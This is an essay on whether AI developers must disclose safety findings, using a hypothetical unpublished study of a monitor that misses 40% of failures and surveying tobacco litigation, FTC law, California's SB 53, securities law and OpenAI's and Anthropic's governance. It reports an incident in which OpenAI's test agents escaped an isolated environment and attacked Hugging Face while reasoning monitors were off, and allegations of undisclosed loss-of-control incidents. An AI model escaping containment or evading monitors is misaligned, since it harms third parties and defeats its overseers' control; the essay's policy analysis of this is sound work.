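In 1963, while a committee advising the US Surgeon General was reviewing the evidence on smoking, the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine is addictive. The company had research on nicotine that its parent had commissioned, but did not give it to the committee.

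A case much like the test case occurred at Philip Morris twenty years later. Two of its scientists, Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele, found that rats would press a lever repeatedly for doses of nicotine, a standard sign that a drug can be addictive. A journal accepted their paper in 1983, but the company made them withdraw it, and in 1984 it closed their laboratory. DeNoble told Congress about the work in April 1994, two weeks after the heads of seven tobacco companies had testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Philip Morris had by then released him from his confidentiality agreement.

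Plaintiffs argued, with little success, that the tobacco companies' 1954 pledge created a special duty under the law on voluntary undertakings. In 1996 Minnesota's highest court let a health insurer pursue consumer-protection and antitrust claims against the industry, but not its claim of a special duty. Smokers who sued over silence alone also had trouble. In *Burton v. R.J. Reynolds* (2005), a federal appeals court applying Kansas law overturned a verdict for fraudulent concealment, along with $15 million in punitive damages, because the company had no fiduciary relationship with the smoker and so no duty to speak. In 2022 Florida's supreme court held that smokers suing for concealment must show that they relied on some statement by the companies.

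The federal government won its case against the cigarette companies by proving fraud. It sued in 1999 under a racketeering law that let it treat many separate acts of fraud as one scheme. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had deceived the public for about 50 years. They had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive, and had sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise. She also found that they had suppressed research, and the hidden research helped to prove that they knew their claims were false. An appeals court upheld the findings of liability in 2009.

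The closest parallel for AI developers is a company reassuring the public while controlling the scientists who could contradict it. A confidentiality agreement could silence the researcher in the test case, just as one silenced DeNoble. The history also shows that a company can fund a lot of published research while withholding the results that matter most to its customers.

But the tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI developers often publicly acknowledge the danger. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both said that AI could be catastrophic. No court has found that OpenAI or Anthropic ran anything like the tobacco scheme. Someone could also use an AI safety finding, such as a list of the actions that a monitor overlooks, to hurt people, which nobody could have done with the rat study.

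But the developers' frankness about distant dangers is a weaker defence than it looks. A customer who has read that AI might one day destroy humanity still doesn't know that the monitor they bought misses 40% of known failures. If anything, that frankness makes customers more likely to believe the company when it vouches for a current product.

### Consumer protection law in 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its longstanding policy, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. It also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the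 FTC, independent tests had shown 53% accuracy on general text. If the company in the test case advertised a 95% catch rate and withheld the 60% result, its position would be similar, or worse because it ran the damaging test itself.

On October 14, 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing a person familiar with the investigation, that the FTC wanted records of safety incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials. The agency can use these to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers. It could learn of an unpublished finding this way, though a demand for documents doesn't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

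Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Eight more states sued on the day the FTC made its demands. Iowa's attorney general accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe even though it gives dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it keeps adding safeguards.

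Florida cites a public international study to show that ChatGPT is unreliable. In that study, AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of their answers about world events. Outsiders can usually prove deception only with evidence they already have, unless a court or agency makes the company hand over more evidence.

In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports the nonprofits' claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. No court had ruled on the suit by November 13, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,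 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs write that the companies "have been frank" about the danger. Their case relies on the companies' own warnings and has little to do with concealment. If the suit succeeded because of those warnings, developers' lawyers would have a new reason to advise against publishing bad news.

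California's law can apply to a company's statements about its ethics. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court held that Nike's letters and press releases defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, so Nike could be sued if they were misleading. Research papers have more protection. In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to treat a scientific article's conclusions as false advertising, although a competitor complained that it omitted relevant data. A developer therefore runs less legal risk with a selective paper than with a selective advertisement, even if its customers read both.

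### Statements to investors

CBS News reported that Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, so it now has public shareholders who could sue over what it tells them. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P* notes that the Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act. Section 11 makes a company liable for leaving a required material fact out of its registration statement, even if the omission made nothing else misleading. Investors suing under Section 11 don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

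A miss rate would be material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. A 40% miss rate might well qualify if the monitored model brought in most of the company's revenue, but probably wouldn't if the model were a minor product.

Companies can also mislead by describing a known problem as a possibility. In 2018 Alphabet, Google's parent, discovered that a flaw in its social network had exposed users' private data. It then told investors in its quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the investors' fraud claim over those reports proceed. A developer that knew one of its monitors missed 40% of dangerous actions would be taking a considerable legal risk if it told investors that its monitors "may fail to detect" such actions.

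OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, so Section 11 doesn't apply to it. The anti-fraud rule does, because it also covers private sales of shares.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the only law discussed here that the state's legislators wrote specifically for AI developers. It prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework, comply with it and not mislead anyone about whether they do. The ban on misleading statements exempts those a developer makes reasonably and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of yearly revenue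 for any developer above the $500 million threshold. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model evading its developer's control. The 40% miss rate would matter under the law only if the failures the monitor misses could contribute to harm on that scale.

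The law also requires developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, with each new model. Developers may cut material from these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each cut as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They may not cut material because it is embarrassing, and the attorney general could later find out whether a company had used security as a pretext. These rules don't apply to research papers, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish them.

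Enforcement is SB 53's weak point. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Laws that reward promising less

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to suspend any model whose monitor misses more than 10% of known failures. If a researcher reports that the monitor misses 40% and the company keeps selling the model, it has broken its framework and can be fined. A competitor whose monitor is equally bad but whose framework sets no such limit can't be fined under that rule.

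Critics say OpenAI's two frameworks illustrate this incentive. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release. In May 2026, OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework SB 53 requires, so the penalties for departing from a framework apply to that document. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the older framework. According to the coalition, OpenAI commits in the Preparedness Framework to stop development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities and to work with third parties on testing. The newer framework omits the commitment to stop, and OpenAI writes only that it "may solicit" outside experts' input.

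OpenAI says the two documents serve different purposes. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. This is a fair reason to have two documents, since a company trying out new safety practices will want to revise them without risking a fine each time, and might publish fewer of them if each became binding. But it also largely supports the critics' point, because the practices OpenAI keeps outside the legal framework are the ones it can drop most easily.

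The older framework has some legal force. If OpenAI falsely told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework's rules on catastrophic risk, it could break SB 53's general ban on misleading statements. If it openly abandoned those rules, it would break neither that ban nor the duty to follow its legal framework. Legislators could narrow this gap by setting minimum safeguards themselves, but SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the developer.

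A contributor to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly objects that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. Economists have a partial answer, which is that if buyers know a seller has tested its product, and they can check any figure it publishes, they will take silence as a sign of a bad result, so sellers with decent results will publish them. But the customers in the test case don't know the study exists and couldn't check the figure without the paper.

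### Withdrawing the claim

The company in the test case could delete the 95% figure from its website, describe the monitor as "an additional layer of protection", and keep the paper private. New customers would then have no false statement to complain about, although they would know less than before. Workado's settlement similarly required it to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support and to tell its customers about the case, but didn't require it to publish research on its detector.

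People who have already seen the claim need a correction as well as its deletion. The makers of Listerine had advertised it for decades as a remedy for colds, and in 1977 a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that stopping the advertisements would leave the false belief in place. The company had to state in its next $10 million or so of advertising that Listerine would not help prevent colds or sore throats. By the same reasoning, a developer that has advertised a 95% catch rate owes its existing customers a correction, and probably the 40% figure, because they need it to decide how closely to watch the model. The developer could send them that figure in a two-line notice and still refuse to let the researcher publish.

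## Nonprofit control and charitable purpose at OpenAI

The law on misleading statements applies to every developer, but OpenAI's business is also controlled by a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's directors must serve its stated purpose, and officials in two states can take them to court if they don't. A critic could therefore argue that a charity meant to benefit humanity must not withhold safety findings that people need.

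### What binds a charity's directors

A corporation states its purpose in its founding document, the certificate of incorporation. A charity may pursue only that purpose, whereas an ordinary business can usually do anything lawful. According to an open letter from Not For Private Gain (2025) to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, not to advance anyone's private gain.

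The leading Delaware case is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation. The state's supreme court held that the people who control a charity have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is *ultra vires*, or beyond the charity's powers. The coalition quoted these words in opposing OpenAI's first restructuring plan, which would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

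Charity directors also owe the two duties of any corporate director, loyalty and care. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation, which for a charity means for its purpose, and not for themselves or anyone else. Care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and in Delaware they generally breach this duty only through gross negligence.

Courts apply both duties with considerable deference to directors. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Unless someone rebuts that presumption, the judge won't ask whether the decision was wise. In *Oberly* the court gave charity directors similar latitude.

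OpenAI's directors have unusually wide latitude because its purpose, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, is so broad. If a charity exists to run a children's hospital, a judge can see whether the directors have closed the hospital. It is much harder to show that a decision about one research paper made AGI less beneficial.

### Whether withholding a finding could breach these duties

Suppose the Foundation's directors learn that the monitor in the test case misses 40% of known failures and agree to keep this quiet. If they are worried about attackers, they can easily defend the decision as serving humanity.

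Even if the directors' real worry is embarrassment, they could argue that withholding the monitor's miss rate protects money meant for medical research and other good causes. In September 2026 the Foundation's stake in the business was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. If disclosure lowered the value of the business by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice the minimum it had planned in March to spend over the next year. A judge who applied the business judgment rule might accept this argument, although OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, which includes the customers who rely on the monitor.

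The presumption in the directors' favour would fail if they had acted for investors. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group. Under Delaware law, serving on two boards doesn't weaken a director's duty of loyalty to either, so a director who hid the finding to help investors sell their shares at a good price would breach the duty owed to the Foundation. But a plaintiff would need evidence of that motive, and a fall in the share price hurts the Foundation as well as the investors.

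Directors can also be liable for failing to find out about serious risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety, the company's most important risk. By the same reasoning, directors who oversee an AI developer should make a good-faith effort to ensure that reports of failing safeguards reach them. That duty would help the researcher get the finding to the board, but it would not help the researcher publish it.

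A single refusal to publish is unlikely to breach the duties of OpenAI's directors, but a settled practice of hiding safeguard failures to please investors plausibly would, because no sensible account of the charity's purpose includes it.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The restructuring agreements of October 2025 add more definite obligations. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun reviewing OpenAI's plans a year earlier, when OpenAI still intended to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice credits Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with getting OpenAI to change course. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose. A more critical response, Not For Private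 Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), calls the outcome inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal.

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of 28 numbered paragraphs with the nonprofit, and Delaware's conditions are largely the same. None of the terms in either state is about publishing research, so a critic has to derive a duty to publish from terms written for other purposes.

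Paragraph 5 is of little help. It confirms that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", but only in accordance with Delaware law, so it does not change the deference that Delaware courts show to directors.

### Whether paragraph 4 freezes the Charter

Paragraph 4 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". If this requirement fixed the Charter's 2018 text, OpenAI would need the attorney general's agreement to drop its commitment to the broad adoption of safety research, because under paragraph 27 neither side can end the memorandum alone.

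That reading has some support. Both sides used the same text in October 2025, which they identified as the Charter published at a particular web address. Bonta also stated in paragraph 28 that he was relying on what OpenAI had told him.

The drafters restricted changes to the mission and governance guidelines much more clearly than changes to the Charter. The nonprofit's mission remains the one "currently codified" in its certificate (paragraph 3). OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its governance guidelines or the statement of its mission (paragraph 7), and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of that mission (paragraph 19). Neither the approval requirement nor the notice requirement mentions the Charter, and OpenAI can edit what appears at its own web address. The better reading is that OpenAI may amend the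 Charter but may not take it down.

OpenAI must also act on the Charter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI Group committed to using the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. Running the business on Altman's five newer principles while keeping the Charter online only as a historical document would be hard to reconcile with either agreement. Even if the Charter stayed unchanged, OpenAI would keep its present discretion over which findings to share.

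### Whether refusing a paper is a safety and security issue

Paragraph 8 is the most useful to a critic. It requires OpenAI Group's certificate to make the Group's board "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues related to OpenAI. The directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". They may weigh profit on other matters, so it matters a good deal whether a refusal to publish the monitor paper counts as a safety and security issue.

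The wording favours the critic, because "issues related to the OpenAI enterprise" is broader than decisions about releasing models. The paper is about the failure of a safeguard on a product that people are using. Whether those users know about the failure affects how closely they watch the model, and therefore how much harm it can do.

OpenAI could reply that publishing papers is an ordinary part of running a research business. Paragraph 9 describes the Safety and Security Committee's work as overseeing safety processes "with respect to model development and deployment", which suggests that the drafters had in mind how OpenAI builds and releases models. If every publication decision about safety were a safety issue, the choice of which conference to attend might be one too.

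The most sensible interpretation treats decisions about how to respond to a finding as safety issues, but not ordinary editorial decisions about the paper that reports it. Whether to keep selling the model, repair the monitor or warn customers is a safety issue on any natural reading. So is a decision to block the paper to conceal the failure. A decision to delay the paper for a month because it is badly written isn't. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase, as Not For Private Gain points out, so outsiders can't tell whether its interpretation is close to this one.

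Even where paragraph 8 applies, it excludes certain reasons for refusing without requiring publication. In the three variants of the test case:

- The directors could still refuse because of attackers, since preventing misuse serves the mission.
- Embarrassment would no longer be an acceptable reason if it mattered only because of sales or the share price.
- They could not protect a trade secret for the sake of stockholders, but they might argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission.

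That last argument could justify secrecy for almost any commercial reason, including avoiding embarrassment. OpenAI already describes its structure as one in which mission and commercial success advance together. If directors may treat every dollar of revenue as a contribution to the mission, the ban on considering stockholders' interests has no effect. For the ban to have some effect, directors would have to explain how keeping this particular secret makes AGI safer or more beneficial, without relying on money being generally useful. The same requirement would defeat the Foundation's argument about its endowment if the question came before the Group's board.

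Paragraph 8 binds the Group's directors and the committee, but a research manager or a lawyer would normally decide whether to publish a paper, so the board might never hear of a refusal.

### What the Safety and Security Committee could do

The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and paragraph 9 gives it an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions. OpenAI had to put this right into a contract between the nonprofit and the Group and give the attorney general a copy. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the Group's. Paragraph 11 allows the committee to require "mitigation measures", up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

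If the researcher's finding reached the committee, the committee could probably order the Group to warn customers, since a warning reduces the danger from a weak monitor. It could also hold back the next model until the Group had repaired the monitor. A conference paper would be hard to classify as a mitigation measure, though perhaps less so if other developers were using the same design. Still, the power to stop a product launch would give the committee considerable bargaining power over whether the paper is published.

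Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not pushed back. The dates of those delays and the reasons for them are not public.

Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that it has dedicated staff. Such a committee depends heavily on the information the company chooses to send it. Kolter can attend the Group's board meetings and receives safety information sent to that board, but he would not automatically receive a draft blocked by a manager two levels below the board.

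### Access to research and public reports

Under paragraph 13, the Foundation can ask for the Group's advanced research and help from the Group's employees, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for the mission. If the Foundation and the Group disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. So the Foundation could request the monitor study and ask the researcher to explain it.

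It is less clear whether it could then publish the study. Any access to research has to preserve the value of the Group's intellectual property. That condition would protect the monitor's design, but it would be hard to claim that it also covers a bad result just because the result is embarrassing.

The Foundation doesn't seem inclined to use the paragraph this way. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a grantmaking organisation, not a research one, and that the Group does OpenAI's AI research and ensures safety.

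Paragraph 17 requires public reports on the Group's progress toward its mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published the first by early September 2026, about seven weeks before the anniversary of the restructuring. Claims Journal (2026) notes that the board of a public benefit corporation has wide discretion in weighing the interests the corporation affects, and paragraph 17 does not list topics the reports must cover. The board could therefore meet the requirement without mentioning research. Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the first report, including the committee's decisions and how OpenAI informed the committee of incidents, but even these critics did not ask which safety papers OpenAI had refused to release.

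The attorney general's office offers a less visible route to disclosure. Paragraph 18 entitles it to quarterly meetings with senior people at the Group and to "timely information" about operations and progress toward the mission. Bonta's staff could ask how many safety papers OpenAI had blocked and why. They would then know whether the refusals followed a pattern, though what they learned would not automatically become public.

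### Two accounts of compliance

OpenAI's first year under the agreements included a serious safety failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that they did not need to stop it. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

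The coalition reviewed the agreements point by point that September. The table lists the coalition's verdicts on the paragraphs most relevant to safety findings, alongside what OpenAI has said or done.

| Paragraph | Commitment | Critics' verdict | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Publish the Charter | Compliant | It has kept the Charter online |
| 8 | Consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | It says it has strengthened its safeguards |
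| 9 | Approval right for the committee | Presumed compliant | It has not published the contract |
| 11 | Power to halt releases | Compliant | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| 13 | Resources for the nonprofit | Potentially noncompliant | It has not published the services agreement |
| 14 | A second director on the nonprofit's board only | To be determined | It appointed Paul Christiano on September 9 |
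| 17 | Yearly public reports | To be determined | The first was due around the end of October |

Christiano is a well-known AI safety researcher, and his appointment met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI Report Card, a website run by critics, acknowledges this but concludes that OpenAI met only the minimum for nonprofit control, not the intent. It also treats the memorandum as requiring proper staff for the Safety and Security Committee. This slightly overstates paragraph 13, which obliges the Group to supply what the nonprofit reasonably requires but doesn't mention the committee.

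The evidence on paragraph 8 is also less conclusive than the critics suggest. The attack shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, and probably that people made poor decisions, but it doesn't show that the Group's directors weighed profits when they should have considered only the mission, or even that they considered the tests.

OpenAI responds that it has been open about what went wrong. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside groups examine its models and monitoring systems from the inside. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on publication and responsible disclosure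 periods. An outside assessor who found the monitor's 40% miss rate might therefore have a clearer route to publishing it than the company's own researcher.

Bonta disagrees that OpenAI has been open. On November 16 he sued the Foundation and the Group. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information on all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and redacted messages.

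These are allegations about an incident count, not a research paper, and some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial. But the dispute is close to the embarrassment variant of the test case, because OpenAI published a good deal about its failures and, according to an official, withheld more than it published.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk came closer than anyone else to getting a court to decide what OpenAI's founding purpose requires. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million, and left its board in 2018. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and filed a broader one in federal court in August.

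In the first suit he alleged a "Founding Agreement" with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. He claimed it had two main terms: OpenAI would be a nonprofit developing AGI for humanity's benefit, and it would be open source, keeping its technology secret only where safety required it and not for commercial reasons. In the test case, the second term would allow OpenAI to withhold the monitor's design because of attackers, but not as a trade secret. Because that term was about technology, it would not obviously have covered the miss rate.

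OpenAI responded by publishing old emails. In one from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, told Musk that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it came closer to building advanced AI. Sutskever wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". The exchange is strong evidence against an agreement to publish everything, but weaker evidence against an agreement to publish safety findings, because Sutskever's concern was that openness would help someone unscrupulous to build a dangerous system.

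Musk then asked the federal court to stop OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She found it debatable whether the emails and other communications had created a contract or a charitable trust, which commits property to a charitable purpose. She called the record a "toss-up" and held that Musk had not shown he was likely to win. She also wrote that if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaking it, fairness would favour an injunction.

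In January 2026 the judge let Musk's case against OpenAI go to trial. OpenAI had argued that Musk lacked standing, partly because some of his money had reached it through intermediaries such as a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. She rejected the argument because accepting it would have left many donors unable to enforce the terms of their gifts.

She also found enough evidence for a jury to consider promissory fraud, which means making a promise without intending to keep it. In private notes from late 2017, Brockman worried that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they switched to a for-profit structure a few months later.

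By the time the trial began in April, Musk had dropped his contract and fraud claims. The main remaining claims were that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. In May an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding. Such time limits generally run from when a claimant knew or should have known of the wrong, and OpenAI had created its for-profit subsidiary more than five years before the federal suit. Musk said he would appeal.

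OpenAI won, but the verdict did not approve its secrecy. It did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether openness was one of its terms, or whether OpenAI had broken it. Because Musk had withdrawn the contract and fraud claims, nobody ruled on whether there was a Founding Agreement or whether the founders meant what they said. Nor did anyone have to decide what the nonprofit's certificate requires, or whether a charity for humanity's benefit may hide safety findings.

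California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, so the time limit doesn't protect OpenAI from the state either.

### Who can enforce OpenAI's purpose

Attorneys general are the main enforcers. Jennings of Delaware can act because the nonprofit is incorporated there, and Bonta of California can act because it holds charitable assets there. If OpenAI breached the memorandum, Bonta could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, which both sides accepted in paragraph 24 as the court for disputes.

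Some donors can sue as well. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation enforce the conditions it had attached to a $1 million gift for a professorship at UCLA, and held that the attorney general's power to enforce such gifts was not exclusive. A donor who paid for a study of OpenAI's monitors on the written condition that OpenAI publish the results would have a good claim if it refused, but someone who gave to OpenAI's general funds because they admired its openness would have a much weaker one.

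California's statute for its own charities also lets directors, officers, and anyone the attorney general authorizes as a "relator" sue over a breach of charitable trust. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so the statute may not apply to it directly, but the list is typical of who can sue over such breaches. An ordinary researcher isn't on the list but could write to the attorney general and ask him to act, though he would have no obligation to do so.

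The public can't sue over the memorandum either. Its parties are OpenAI and the attorney general, acting for the people of California. A member of the public might claim to be an intended beneficiary, but California's supreme court rejected a similar claim in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974). Three companies had contracted with the federal government to train and hire unemployed people in East Los Angeles, and did not deliver the jobs. The residents could not enforce the contracts, because the government had made them for a broad public purpose without showing any intention to let individuals claim compensation.

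A researcher also could not treat OpenAI's early statements about publishing as terms of the memorandum. Under paragraph 25, the memorandum contains all the terms the parties agreed on, so the 2015 announcement and the 2016 tax-exemption application are not part of it.

OpenAI may still owe the researcher and the public something even if they can't sue, though its lawyers might conclude otherwise. Charitable trusts have commonly lacked a beneficiary who could sue, and for centuries English law has left their enforcement mainly to the attorney general. A trustee who spends an orphanage's money on himself does wrong even if no official notices. If the Foundation's directors hid a dangerous failure for the sake of investors, they would likewise breach their duty as soon as they hid it, even if Attorney General Bonta never found out.

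But if enforcement is left to officials, the duty stays vague until a court rules on it. An attorney general has limited staff and chooses the claims most likely to succeed. Bonta brought his November suit under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so a judge could decide it without saying what OpenAI's charitable purpose requires. Boone reports that Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI does business. Any such changes are more likely to concern how OpenAI tests its models than what its researchers may publish.

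## What public benefit corporation status requires

Anthropic's mission has legal force mainly through Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which also governs OpenAI Group. Anthropic is not a charity, so no state official supervises it as one. The Delaware law allows directors to publish a safety finding even if doing so hurts the company, but it gives almost nobody the power to make them publish.

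### Three interests and a safe harbour

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Almost anything qualifies if it helps people other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, and the listed examples include scientific and technological effects. A developer could therefore name the publication of safety research as its benefit. Anthropic's stated purpose is much broader, though its *Form S-1* (2026) specifies the responsible development and "maintenance" of advanced AI.

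The duty to balance this benefit against profit and the interests of affected people comes from section 365(a), which assigns no weights. A board that gave humanity 10% of its attention and stockholders 90% would not obviously break it. (At OpenAI Group, the mission-only rule displaces this balancing on safety and security issues.)

Section 365(b) removes most of the legal risk for directors. They owe no duty to anyone merely because that person would benefit from the mission or suffer from the company's conduct. In the test case, the directors must weigh the interests of a customer with a failing monitor, but the statute gives them no duty to that customer. It also makes their duties to the company and its stockholders easy to meet, through what lawyers call a safe harbour. A balancing decision satisfies those duties if the directors are informed and disinterested and the decision is not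 one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

Under Section 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. If there is no conflict, a failure to balance doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let companies shield directors from damages and pay their legal costs, unless the company's certificate sets a stricter rule.

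### A report that need reach only stockholders

Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

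The statement could reveal the finding in the test case. If the board's objective were to keep deployed models under effective supervision, and its standard were the share of known failures that the monitors catch, the statement would have to include the 60% catch rate. But the board chooses the objectives and standards. If it measured safety by research spending or papers published instead, the statement would not have to include the catch rate.

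The law firm Morrison Foerster warns boards to treat the statement as a legal obligation, not a marketing exercise. The company doesn't have to publish it, although one with many thousands of public stockholders could hardly keep it private.

### How much stock it takes to sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and under section 367 the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less.

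Anthropic's valuation rose sharply when it listed. *The Filing*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, puts its last private valuation at $965 billion, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) gives the valuation at the offer price. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading. The valuations are approximate because they can include shares the company has not yet issued.

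| Situation | Value of Anthropic | Test that applies | Holding needed to sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last private valuation | $965 billion | 2% | $19.3 billion |
| Offer price, had it stayed unlisted | About $1.5 trillion | 2% | About $30 billion |
| Listed, at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion | $2 million | 24,097 shares |
| Listed, at $111.50 a share | Over $2 trillion | $2 million | 17,938 shares |

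Before the listing, even a co-founder might have held too few shares to bring the case. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, which gives each co-founder roughly 1.4%. Now a hundred investors with $20,000 in shares each could bring the case together, and so might a researcher paid partly in company stock.

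OpenAI Group is still unlisted, so shareholders need at least 2% of its shares to sue over its public-benefit duties. If the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion is still about 26% of the business, a 2% stake would cost around $15 billion. The Foundation and Microsoft could sue, but almost no outsider could.

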